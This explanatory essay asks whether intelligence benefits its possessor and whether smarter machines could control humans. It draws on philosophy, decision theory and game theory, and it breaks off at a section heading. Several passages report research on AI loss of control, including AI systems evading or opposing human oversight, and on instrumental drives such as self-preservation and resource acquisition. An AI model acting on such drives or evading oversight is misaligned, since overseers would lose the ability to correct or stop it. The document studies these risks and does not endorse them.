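# Whether Greater Intelligence Benefits Its Possessor, and Whether Smarter Machines Could Control Humans

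## What the two questions ask

Philosophers, biologists and psychologists ask whether greater intelligence benefits the creature that has it. For example, they ask whether a cleverer crow raises more chicks, or whether a cleverer person lives a longer or happier life. Computer scientists and people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether machines that process information better than people do would end up controlling humans. Processing information means gathering, storing and transforming signals so that they can guide action, which brains, thermostats and computers all do to some degree.

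Much of the disagreement about both questions arises because "intelligent", "good for" and "control" each have several meanings, and a claim that is true under one meaning is often false under another.

### Intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared ten psychologists' definitions of intelligence to find what they have in common. Nearly all describe an individual acting in some environment and succeeding at something. Most also stress learning and new situations, which implies that the individual does not fully know the environment beforehand. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that perceives and acts, so the definition covers people, dogs and programs. Agents achieve these goals by learning, predicting and choosing well.

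They also gave the idea a mathematical form. An agent π sends actions to an environment μ and receives back observations and rewards, which are numbers showing how well it is doing. Let V(π, μ) be the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, capped at 1. Its universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments that respect the cap, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Simple environments therefore count for more than complicated ones, in the spirit of Occam's razor. Nobody can compute K in general, so the measure is a theoretical one, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that it is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence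 to decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That objection has some force here. An animal lives in one intricate world, and the formula gives it little credit for doing well there. The informal definition does not depend on the weighting.

Whether intelligence benefits its possessor depends on how intelligent people fare on average, over the situations they actually meet. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks of each one, "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has noticed the pattern and answers yes, but this time the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have answered no and lived. Yes was still the intelligent answer, given what the player could know, so one clever person's misfortune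 is very weak evidence about whether intelligence is good to have.

This definition distinguishes intelligence from knowledge and from skill at a single task, both of which people confuse with it. A library holds a great deal of knowledge but can't use it, and Legg and Hutter require that an agent be able to use what it knows. The distinction between knowledge and intelligence also matters for policy, and it appears in the title of *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). Skill at a single task isn't enough either. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but if the rules of chess had changed, Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, while Deep Blue would have been useless until its engineers reworked it.

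Wisdom involves judging which goals are worth having, whereas the definition of intelligence leaves goals open. A successful swindler may be very intelligent but not at all wise. *Computing Machinery and Knowledge* (2020) draws the distinction differently, suggesting that conscious reflection on what one knows might better be called wisdom. In the debate about machines, Müller and Cannon think the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses, one in the conclusion that a superintelligent machine would escape human control and another in the claim that such a machine could have any goal. Häggström (2021) replies to their paper and thinks the argument survives this objection.

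Legg and Hutter count consciousness only so far as it makes a measurable difference to performance, though they do not deny that it exists. By their definition, an agent could be highly intelligent and feel nothing. Brain size is also different from intelligence. A sperm whale's brain weighs around eight kilograms, more than five times as much as a human's, but few people would rank the whale as more intelligent. Size is at best a rough stand-in that researchers use when they cannot measure behaviour.

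### Good for whom, and in what sense

The possessor of intelligence is the individual animal, person or machine that has it. A biologist who calls a trait good for its possessor usually means that it raises fitness, an organism's expected contribution of offspring to later generations. A philosopher is more likely to mean that it raises well-being, which is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers disagree about what well-being is, and the main candidates are pleasure, getting what one wants, and a list of goods, such as friendship, that count whether or not one wants them. An economist might mean only that the trait helps the individual reach more of its goals, whatever they are.

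Contraception shows how these meanings can differ. A woman might want to be a concert pianist and not want children. She understands how pregnancy comes about, plans ahead, uses contraception reliably for thirty years and has the career she hoped for. Her foresight served her goals very well, but it was about as bad for her fitness as an early death, unless she spent some of the time helping nieces and nephews who carry some of the same genes. It may or may not have improved her well-being. She might love the life, or she might find at fifty that touring has made her lonely and that she had wanted the wrong thing.

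Fitness and intelligence can diverge just as widely between species. Legg and Hutter remark that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if intelligence were measured by survival or number of offspring.

Defining intelligence as the ability to reach goals does not quite settle whether more of it is good for its possessor, even when "good" means reaching more goals. The definition covers a wide range of environments, and an animal may live in only a few of them, where a fixed habit might work as well as thinking. The definition also leaves out the resources that intelligence requires. Brain tissue uses energy and learning takes time, whether or not the animal ever meets a problem hard enough to make them worthwhile. Others may also treat an agent differently once they know it is clever, and it is not obvious that they will treat it better.

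A trait can also benefit an individual without benefiting its species. In a dense forest, each tree gains light by growing taller than its neighbours, but when all of them grow taller, they share the same light as before and have more wood to maintain. Cleverness that an animal uses mainly to outwit its own kind could work the same way. One individual's cleverness can also benefit the group more than the individual. If one person invents a better fish trap and a thousand others copy it, the inventor gets only a small share of the benefit.

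*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things like tools. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. If that is right, human success owes much to what people learn from each other, and it is weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence benefits the individual who has it.

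### Control

Control is the ability to bring a system to a chosen state and keep it there despite disturbances. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines it more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This definition excludes outcomes that would have happened anyway, such as the sunrise, and outcomes that depend on luck, such as winning a fair lottery.

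Influence is much easier to achieve than control. A volcano can ruin harvests across a continent without controlling anything. But influence can also destroy someone else's control. An office that easily handles one freedom-of-information request may miss its legal deadlines when a thousand arrive at once, even though the people who sent them haven't gained control of the office. Chin and colleagues argue that people could similarly lose control through disruption by AI alone, without any machine gaining it.

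Being better than someone at a task is also different from controlling them. A sheepdog runs faster than the shepherd and probably understands the flock better, but the shepherd decides where the sheep go, without needing to direct each one.

Control also differs from the wish to dominate. Many people have wanted to dominate others without being able to, and a system can gain control without wanting it if people voluntarily hand it decisions and later come to depend on it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports a similar distinction from the International AI Safety Report. In passive loss of control, competitive pressure and trust lead people to delegate important decisions, which then become too complex or opaque for them to oversee. In active loss of control, the only kind that involves anything like a struggle, AI systems evade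 or oppose human oversight.

Perhaps the most useful point in Chin and colleagues' account is that control exists at several levels, since people pursue small goals for the sake of larger ones. Losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one, so it is always worth asking who has lost control and over which goal. If a delivery driver loses control of his truck, the company can send a replacement and keep control of its deliveries. If an earthquake stops most of its trucks at once, the company may well have lost that control. Chin and colleagues also use the example of the *Titanic*. Had the iceberg ruptured only four watertight compartments, the crew would have lost those compartments but could probably still have sailed on to New York. It ruptured five, and the ship sank. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, most passengers would probably have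 reached New York.

This account is so broad that it counts a broken thermostat as a loss of control, and Chin and colleagues accept that such losses have existed for a long time. The worry about machines is narrower, though it has no agreed definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the existing definitions and found too little agreement for policymakers to work with. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) quotes two prominent ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines the risk as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition, in which one or more systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

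Neither definition includes what is at stake, which seems essential to the question of whether machines could control humans. Loss of human control is therefore best understood as people no longer being able to steer or stop AI systems on matters that are decisive for them. This would include a power grid that nobody could take back from its software, but not a spam filter that nobody could fix.

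### Why the questions are linked

If intelligence helps achieve any goal, the smarter party should usually win a conflict, and a machine much smarter than people should prevail over them. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) bases this argument on humans' dominance over physically stronger animals, and cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's remark that less intelligent things have no good record of controlling more intelligent ones. If intelligence is instead costly, or helps only with certain problems, the argument is weaker. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* questions whether intelligence is the best explanation for human control, and points out that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape much of the process that produces AI.

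Answering one question does not settle the other. The extra food a large brain needs may hold back clever animals, but energy may be no obstacle to a machine whose owners pay for the electricity. A machine could also gain control without winning any conflict if people simply handed decisions over to it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can establish what follows from what, for instance whether intelligence must be useful to anyone who wants anything at all, but not how large the benefit is in actual lives. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can prove that a better reasoner does worse in some precisely described situation. One such proof refutes the claim that greater intelligence always benefits its possessor, but it doesn't show how often the situation arises.

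Evolutionary reasoning is about fitness, and applies only indirectly to anything else. It can explain why a trait with drawbacks would stay rare, but a trait may also be rare because no lineage happened to go through the steps needed to evolve it. Breeding experiments come closest to showing cause. Researchers select animals for learning ability over many generations and see what else changes. The setting is artificial, though, and the kind of learning is narrow. Field studies observe animals in natural settings, but clever animals may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better territories. Similarly, in studies that follow people from a childhood test into old age, those who scored higher may also differ in family background. These studies are almost the only source of numbers on well-being, but they cover only the range of human intelligence.

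A mathematical theorem about control can show that any controller lacking a certain capacity will fail, but not that having the capacity is enough to succeed, and it applies only where its assumptions hold. A well-documented case from nature or society in which a less intelligent party controls a more intelligent one would prove that such control is possible. It would not establish how typical this is, since people tend to remember striking cases. Experiments that set machines against people can measure which performs better under fixed rules, but the stakes are usually low and a researcher can stop the trial. AI systems in use have real stakes, and observing them can show what people actually delegate and whether they can take it back. Applying those observations to superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, requires extrapolation.

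## Philosophical arguments about the value of intelligence to the one who has it

Philosophers who think a good mind benefits its owner mostly argue that it helps people make good use of whatever else they have. Those who disagree mostly argue that understanding the world is painful.

### Plato's argument about use

In Plato's dialogue *Euthydemus*, from around 380 BC, Socrates asks a young man named Cleinias how people can be happy. They agree that happiness seems to come from having good things, such as wealth, health and power. Socrates then argues that good things benefit only people who use them, just as a carpenter gains nothing from his tools and wood if he never works. Using them badly is worse than not using them at all. A carpenter uses wood well because he knows carpentry, and Socrates thinks that knowledge guides the use of wealth and health in the same way. He concludes that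 these things do more harm than their opposites when ignorance guides them and more good when wisdom does, so they are worth nothing in themselves and wisdom is the only good.

Socrates argues that assets can make a foolish person worse off. He points out that a poor man does less than a rich one, and so makes fewer mistakes and suffers less from them. He says the same of a slow man compared with a quick one, and of someone with dull senses compared with someone with keen ones. Socrates therefore counts quickness among the things that wisdom has to guide. He is more explicit in Plato's *Meno*, where he lists courage, memory and "intelligence" (in Lamb's 1924 translation) among the qualities that harm people who lack sense. Jowett translates the last of these as "quickness of apprehension", which is closer to the Greek *eumathia*, ease in learning.

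The argument supports wisdom, and treats cleverness as an asset like money. Both affect how much a person can do, but wisdom determines whether doing it helps or harms them. For example, a quick learner with poor judgement might master trading with borrowed money in a month, then lose a house that a slower learner would have kept.

Intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense includes choosing effective means, not just quickness, but unlike Plato's wisdom, it leaves the goals open. *Complex Wisdom in the Euthydemus* (2020) argues that Plato's wisdom combines ordinary productive knowledge with ethical knowledge, and makes its possessor happy only when it includes both. On that reading, intelligence provides at most the productive knowledge.

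Socrates cannot say what the second part is. He argues that even knowing how to make people immortal would be useless to anyone who didn't know what to do with immortality, so he and Cleinias look for an art that includes knowing how to use what it produces. They reject the general's art, because a general who captures a city has to hand it over to a statesman. The statesman's art looks more promising, but the only real benefit it could give people is wisdom. They can't say what that wisdom would be for, except making other people wise in turn.

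His conclusion also seems too strong. Food nourishes people who lack wisdom, and most people need little wisdom to benefit from not having malaria. *Socrates the stoic?* argues that he literally means that wisdom is the only good, but Jones (2013), in *Wisdom and Happiness in Euthydemus 278–282*, denies that the passage even claims that wisdom is enough for happiness. Jones's reading is easier to defend, because an argument about using things well seems to assume that people have something to use.

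### Good's theorem

Modern decision theory has an exact counterpart to the part of Plato's argument in which knowledge guides choice. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before deciding never lowers the chooser's expected utility. Expected utility is the average value the chooser places on the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the chooser thinks each one is.

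Others found this result before Good. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, credits the philosopher Janina Hosiasson with the first published proof, in 1931. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, says philosophers have neglected her paper, though they now know that Frank Ramsey also anticipated Good. Ramsey's note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, was published in 1990, sixty years after his death.

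Let P(s) be the probability of a state of the world s, and u(a, s) the utility of doing act a in that state. Someone who chooses immediately can expect

V(now) = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) × u(a, s),

where maxₐ means the value for the best available act. Someone who first observes a result e, and then chooses, can expect

V(look) = Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) × u(a, s),

where P(s | e) is the probability of s given e. The theorem states that V(look) ≥ V(now).

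To prove it, let a* be the act that is best without looking. After any result e, the best act is at least as good as a*, since a* is still available:

maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) × u(a, s) ≥ Σₛ P(s | e) × u(a*, s).

Multiplying both sides by P(e) and adding up over all the results turns the left side into V(look). The right side becomes Σₛ P(s) × u(a*, s), which is V(now), because Σₑ P(e) × P(s | e) = P(s). The inequality is strict if some result with positive probability would make another act better than a*.

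Pettigrew illustrates the idea with a person deciding whether to take an umbrella to the shops. Suppose the chance of rain is 40% and the utilities are as follows.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 8 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |

Without a forecast, taking the umbrella is worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2 and leaving it is worth 6, so the walker takes it. Now suppose a free forecast is right 80% of the time, whether or not it is going to rain. After a forecast of rain, the walker still takes the umbrella. After a forecast of dry weather, the chance of rain falls to one in seven, and leaving the umbrella is worth about 8.6, compared with 7.7 for taking it. Averaged over both forecasts, checking the forecast first is worth 7.68, a gain of 0.48.

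The gain is only an average, and on 8% of days the forecast is dry but the walker gets soaked. The gain can also be zero. With these numbers, a sensible walker would never leave the umbrella at home because of a forecast that is right less than two thirds of the time, so that forecast would be worth nothing.

The theorem is about information, but its reasoning also applies to intelligence, which often lets a person get more out of the same information than others do. Suppose an experienced radiologist sees everything in a scan that a student sees, and also a faint shadow that the student misses. She can still do whatever the student would have done, so she will do something different only if she expects a better result.

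### What the theorem assumes

Good's theorem assumes that getting information does not itself leave a person worse off. Wheeler describes the standard view that in every apparent exception it does, in some hidden way. If checking the forecast took enough time to leave the walker worse off by 0.5, it would no longer be worth doing. Thinking takes time and energy too, so an intelligent person may sensibly decide not to think about something.

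The theorem also assumes that people update correctly. In Good's version, they learn something for certain and adjust their probabilities by the standard rule of conditional probability. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to people who learn from uncertain evidence, but they still have to adjust their beliefs by a suitable rule. If they don't, information can harm them. Suppose the forecast is right only 60% of the time, but a walker trusts it completely. He can expect 6.96, which is less than the 7.2 he could expect if he ignored it. A greater ability to find evidence therefore does not always benefit someone who weighs evidence badly.

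Preferences have to stay the same as well, and learning must not be pleasant or unpleasant in itself. Someone who reads the last page of a detective novel first may enjoy the rest less without having reasoned badly. The act of looking also must not change the facts on which the result depends. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes. That verdict is fair when the conclusion is stated without its assumptions, but the proof is sound when they hold. Pettigrew adds that the conclusion can fail for people who follow some rival theories of rational choice, such as those that give extra weight to bad outcomes.

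Finally, Good's chooser is alone. When other people can react to what someone knows, knowing more can leave that person worse off.

### A means to almost any end

Good's theorem holds whatever the chooser wants. Better predictions help someone who wants to cure a disease as well as someone who wants to rob a bank. That makes intelligence a natural instrumental goal, something an agent seeks because it helps with whatever else the agent wants.

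The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that artificial agents with almost any goals would have reason to improve themselves. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed cognitive enhancement, self-preservation and acquiring resources among the few things that agents with very different final goals would probably pursue. But he noted that an agent with reliable expert advisers may need little intelligence of its own, and that one whose final goal is to remain ignorant of something has a reason not to learn it.

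These exceptions make the claim a strong tendency rather than a law. The claim is also about goals, so it doesn't show that intelligence makes anyone's life better. If a man wants to starve himself to a dangerous weight, intelligence may help him hide it from his doctor.

The philosopher Julian Savulescu (2001) argues in *Procreative beneficence* that prospective parents should use genetic information to choose, from the children they could have, the one who is likely to have the best life. He thinks they should consider genes for intelligence as well as genes for disease. His argument assumes that intelligence is an all-purpose good, meaning that it tends to improve a person's life whatever their plans. For example, foresight and a good memory are useful to both farmers and violinists.

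The philosophers J. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon objected that Savulescu had not shown that intelligence promotes well-being. In reply, Saunders (2015) concedes that greater intelligence doesn't necessarily improve well-being, but thinks it plausible that it often does, at least within a certain range. He also argues that the objection defeats Savulescu's principle about choosing children only if intelligence has no net effect on well-being, because if it made lives worse, parents should select for less of it. This second reply defends the principle, but only the first supports the claim that intelligence is good to have.

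### Positional benefits

Saunders also thinks that the effects of intelligence on well-being probably vary at different levels, partly for positional reasons. A benefit is positional if it depends on having more of something than others. For example, if a university admits the hundred best applicants, a girl who becomes cleverer may gain a place, but if all the applicants become cleverer by the same amount, the same hundred still get in.

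A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a person with intelligence x, in a large population whose average is m, gets a benefit of

a × x + b × (x − m).

The first term is the benefit that doesn't depend on anyone else, and the second is the positional benefit. Someone who gains one unit of intelligence alone gets a + b, but if everyone gains one unit, each person gets only a. Suppose a is 2, b is 3, and each unit takes effort and money worth 4. Each person then has a reason to acquire a unit, since they gain 5 and give up 4. But if everyone does so, each person gains 2 and gives up 4, which leaves them all worse off than before.

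So the objection applies only to the positional benefits of intelligence. Someone who reads a medicine label correctly avoids an overdose no matter how well the neighbours read. Some benefits even increase when everyone becomes more intelligent, because a clever person then has better doctors and more interesting conversations. By the same reasoning, someone far cleverer than everyone nearby might be lonely and would benefit from a general rise in intelligence.

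How far intelligence is an all-purpose good for people in general depends on how large these parts are, which philosophers can't work out by reasoning alone. The objection is much weaker when the question is whether intelligence benefits its possessor, because the girl who gets the university place gains even though someone else loses it.

### Schopenhauer and Zapffe

Arthur Schopenhauer argued in *The World as Will and Representation* (1818) that intelligence increases suffering. He thought that the capacity for pain grows with the clarity of consciousness, from simple animals up to humans, and that geniuses suffer most. An animal suffers mainly from what is happening to it now, while a person can also regret the past and dread the future.

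Memory and foresight can also make people happier. Someone can look forward to a holiday for months, or see a dentist before a tooth starts to hurt. Schopenhauer's pessimism therefore also depends on the premise that pleasure is only relief from want or pain. If so, a being who wants more has more to be relieved of and gains nothing overall. Many people would reject this premise, since they can enjoy an unexpected piece of music without having missed it beforehand. In his later essays on the wisdom of life, however, Schopenhauer thought that a rich mind protects its owner from boredom, which he considered one of the two great enemies of happiness.

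In *The Last Messiah* (1933), the Norwegian philosopher Peter Wessel Zapffe tells of a Stone Age hunter who wakes one night and realizes that he is a small creature in an indifferent universe. When animals come to the waterhole, he feels kinship with them and can't kill them. His people later find him sitting there dead. *The View from Mount Zapffe*, in Philosophy Now, compares the story with Plato's allegory of the cave, in which a prisoner leaves the darkness and sees the real world for the first time. The prisoner finds the light painful at first but comes to pity those still inside, whereas the hunter never recovers from his realization.

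In 1933, Zapffe explained the hunter's death by comparing the human mind to the antlers of the extinct giant deer, which he thought had grown too heavy for the animals to survive. Woolfe (2020), in *‘The Last Messiah’ by Peter Wessel Zapffe*, notes that the antlers spanned up to 3.65 metres, but that some researchers now think they had little to do with the extinction. This weakens the comparison, though Woolfe still finds it illuminating.

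Zapffe argues that humans haven't died out because most people limit what they allow themselves to think about. He describes four ways they do this. In isolation, people push disturbing thoughts out of mind and agree not to mention them, especially to children. In anchoring, they attach themselves to something that feels fixed, such as a home, a church or a career. In distraction, they keep their attention busy with new impressions. In sublimation, which he thinks is the rarest, they turn the pain into something valuable, such as a literary tragedy. Zapffe calls his own essay an attempt at sublimation, and says he is not suffering but filling pages for a journal.

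He also thinks technical progress makes the problem worse. As people need less of their mental capacity to cope with their surroundings, more of it goes unused, and they rely more on distraction. He even objected to exploring unmapped country by aeroplane, because one flight uses up discoveries that many people could have made on foot. If he is right, people gradually use their intelligence to eliminate the work that kept it from harming them.

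Almost nothing could count against Zapffe's theory, because despair supports it and Zapffe explains contentment as the defences working. He offers no way to tell a person who is suppressing dread from one who has thought about death and doesn't mind it very much. His argument also seems to require only enough intelligence to understand that one will die. Nearly every adult has that understanding, so even if it is terrible, it doesn't follow that a cleverer person is worse off than a less clever one.

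His essay is still a useful challenge to Good's theorem, which accounts only for how information affects choices. Zapffe thinks knowing certain things hurts directly, whatever a person does about them. If hearing the forecast made the walker's morning worse by more than 0.48, he would do better not to listen. A person might reasonably decline a test for an untreatable disease for the same reason.

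### Mill's competent judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill granted the pessimists that a being with higher faculties needs more to make it happy and can probably suffer more acutely. But he still thought it "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". He argued that a fool who disagrees does so because he knows only his own side of the question, whereas Socrates knows both.

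This reply rests on Mill's test for comparing pleasures. He holds that one pleasure is better than another if almost everyone who has experienced both clearly prefers it, setting aside any feeling of moral obligation, even when it brings more discontent. He thought that such people prefer pleasures that use their higher faculties, and that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that the fool was more satisfied.

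Mill's judges probably cannot settle the matter. Socrates has tried the fool's pleasures, but only with his own mind. He may have found a simple song dull because he understood it so quickly, while the fool may love it. Nobody can try both lives fully and then compare them, because a person who became a fool would lose much of the ability to compare. The nearest substitutes are memories of early childhood or of being drunk, and these give Mill mixed support at best.

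Mill's judges may also prefer intelligence for reasons that have little to do with how well their lives are going. Mill attributes their reluctance to become fools mainly to a sense of dignity, but they may also fear losing the person they are now. A contented fool might be just as reluctant to become an anxious philosopher, and Mill would discount his preference because he has not experienced the alternative. Zapffe also discounts contented people, because he thinks they are hiding from the truth. Both writers are too quick to dismiss people whose experience contradicts their views.

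### Three theories of well-being

Hedonists judge a life by its pleasure and pain, so they value intelligence only for its effects on how people feel. To them, a life full of mathematics is no better than an equally pleasant life full of television. Mill tried to avoid this conclusion by saying that some pleasures are better in kind, but if the better life can contain less enjoyment, it is hard to see how his view is still hedonist. Hedonists therefore need data on how happy intelligent people are before they can say whether intelligence benefits its possessor.

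Good's theorem seems to support the value of intelligence most directly if well-being is getting what one wants, since a better chooser can expect to satisfy more of any fixed set of desires. But intelligence also changes what people want. A woman who learns enough physics to want a theory of quantum gravity has a new desire that she will probably never satisfy. If well-being depends on the share of one's desires that are satisfied, she may have been better off before. If it depends on the total, with stronger desires counting for more, the extra desire does not make her worse off and may lead to other satisfactions. Some desire theorists count only the desires that people would have if they were well informed. On that view, intelligence also helps people notice when they want the wrong thing.

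Objective-list theorists usually count knowledge, achievement and friendship as goods. Intelligence contributes directly to knowledge. In support of this connection, Pettigrew credits the philosopher Graham Oddie with showing that gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of a person's beliefs and often raises it. This holds even for knowledge that nobody will ever use. But gaining knowledge may also make a person lonelier or more anxious, and a list of goods doesn't determine how much friendship or peace of mind a given amount of knowledge is worth. A theorist who gives knowledge great weight can conclude that a miserable genius has a good life, while one who gives more weight to friendship may prefer the life of a kind but less intelligent person with a large family.

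## Games in which the better reasoner wins or loses

Good's theorem about free information applies only to people who choose alone. In a game, other players may respond to what someone knows or can work out, so a good reasoner can do worse than a poor one, though in other games the good reasoner wins easily.

### Ignorance as a bargaining strength

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalled the idea that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength", which he saw in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. Schelling (1980) gives examples in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A man who threatens to stab himself on someone's doorstep unless he gets ten dollars is more likely to get the money if he looks deranged, because nobody would believe the threat from a sensible man. A threat can't deter a small child who doesn't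 understand it.

In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. The table gives one driver's payoffs.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Go straight | 1 | −10 |

Suppose that Anna and Ben both reason well, and neither can tell what the other will do. In equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain by changing strategy alone, each goes straight one time in ten. Either choice then gives each of them an average of −0.1. Now suppose that Ben can't reason about the game at all and always goes straight, and that Anna knows it. Her best choice is to swerve, so she gets −1 and Ben gets 1, which is more than the −0.1 he averaged when he reasoned well.

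Becoming better at predicting people wouldn't help Anna. If Ben can reason after all and knows that she always foresees his choice, he will go straight because he expects her to foresee it and swerve. She would do better if she couldn't predict him, or if he didn't know that she could.

Ben's advantage depends on other drivers knowing about his limitation, and on few of them sharing it. If a share q of all drivers always go straight, and everyone can recognise them, those drivers average 1 − 11q, while good reasoners average −0.1 − 0.9q. When q is above about 11%, drivers like Ben crash into each other so often that the good reasoners do better.

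An intelligent driver can also imitate Ben by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. Schelling called this binding oneself. So Anna's visible freedom to swerve is what harms her, and her intelligence harms her only because it comes with that freedom. But someone with a reputation for cleverness may find it hard to convince other people that they have no other way to steer.

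### Foresight that destroys insurance

In *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that early information can make everyone worse off by destroying insurance. Suppose one farmer's crop fails in wet years and her neighbour's fails in dry years, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. Each harvests 100 sacks of grain in a good year and none in a bad one. Let the value of a harvest be the square root of the number of sacks, so that the first few sacks matter most. Alone, each farmer has an expected value of (10 + 0)/2 = 5. If they agree to share their harvests, each gets 50 sacks every year, which is worth about 7.07. But if a reliable forecast arrives before they agree, the farmer who will have a good harvest gains nothing by sharing it, so each farmer's expected value before the forecast is only 5.

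Now suppose both farmers hear a perfect forecast before they sign the agreement. Whoever is going to have a good year refuses to share, so both are back to an average of 5. The forecast would have done no harm if it had come after they signed, and it might have helped if they could still have planted something else. Hirshleifer's result depends on people being able to use the information to back out of a trade but not to produce more.

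If only the first farmer can forecast the weather and her neighbour doesn't know it, she signs only in years when her own land will flood. She averages about 8.54, and he averages 3.54. Once he finds out, he takes her willingness to sign as proof that his own harvest will be good, so he refuses, and both average 5. Compared with having no forecast, her foresight raises her average by about 1.5 while it is secret, but lowers it by about 2 once her neighbour knows.

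### When evolution favours sophisticated players

Evolutionary game theorists study which ways of playing spread through a population when successful players leave more offspring. In *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, Stahl (1991) asked whether evolution would produce the very intelligent players that game theorists usually assume.

In his model, randomly paired members of a large population play the same game repeatedly. Each "dumb" player inherits a single move and always makes it. First-level smart players know the payoffs and how often the dumb players make each move, and choose only moves that could be best given that knowledge. Second-level players also predict what the first level will do, and so on. Each type's share of the population grows or shrinks depending on whether it earns more or less than average.

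Stahl found that moves which no amount of reasoning could justify die out, along with the dumb players who make them. But a dumb player who inherited the right move earns exactly as much as a smart one, so "being right is just as good as being smart," as Stahl put it. In a country where everyone drives on the right, someone who does so out of habit is as safe as someone who has worked out why he should. Stahl proved that if the overall pattern of play settles down, no level of smartness in the population dies out. If thinking itself lowers a player's payoff, dumb players who inherited the right move do better than smart ones once play has settled.

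Mohlin (2012), in *Evolution of theories of mind*, studied players who reason a fixed number of steps. A level-1 player chooses the best response to someone who picks moves at random, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1, and so on. He found that under plausible conditions, lower-level players survive alongside higher-level ones. In an earlier version (2009), he concluded that the survivors would be relatively unsophisticated, which fits experiments on how people play unfamiliar games.

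The economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein devised a game that shows why thinking further ahead doesn't always help. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. A level 1 player assumes the other's request is random, and the best response to that is 19. A level 2 player expects the other to ask for 19 and so asks for 18, and a level 3 player expects 18 and asks for 17. The table shows what each level earns.

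| | Against level 1 | Against level 2 | Against level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Level 2 | 38 | 18 | 18 |
| Level 3 | 17 | 37 | 17 |

Players do best when they reason exactly one step further than their opponents. A level-3 player does very well against level 2 but earns less against level 1 than a level-1 player does. If these are the only types and level 1 makes up less than a twentieth of the population, level-1 players earn more than level-2 players, who have too few level-1 players to exploit.

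In the centipede game, too, thinking further ahead can leave a player worse off. Two players take turns, and on each turn a player either takes the larger part of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passes. A player who reasons backwards from the last turn will take the money at the first opportunity, when the pot is still small. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a Theory of Mind*, found that natural selection favours limited reasoning in this game, provided that players make reasoning mistakes and the later gains are tempting enough. An optimism bias evolved along with it.

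In all of these models, players face the same game each time. Stahl conjectured that if the game varied, smart players would beat players who inherit only one move. But he thought that dumb players could instead inherit a separate move for each game. With three moves and ten games, there are 59,049 possible sets of inherited moves, and one of them would be right every time.

That reply is much less convincing if new games keep appearing. *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2016) compares players who can learn what others want with less sophisticated players. The sophisticated players have a clear advantage, even if the ability itself carries a small disadvantage, because they can use what they learned about an opponent's preferences in games that neither has played before. In an earlier version, Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2014) say the less sophisticated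 players have to learn each game separately by playing it repeatedly.

This advantage could be large. Ranking ten possible outcomes takes at most 45 pairwise comparisons. But a game in which each player has two moves has four outcomes, and choosing four different ones from the ten and arranging them gives 5,040 possible games. An eleventh outcome requires at most ten more comparisons but adds 2,880 games. Someone who knows what an opponent wants can work out what to do in all of them, whereas someone who relies on habit would have to learn them one at a time.

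So the most important assumption is that new situations keep arising. If they stop, players who rely on habit eventually do as well as those who rely on understanding. The advantage also requires preferences to stay the same long enough to be worth learning.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

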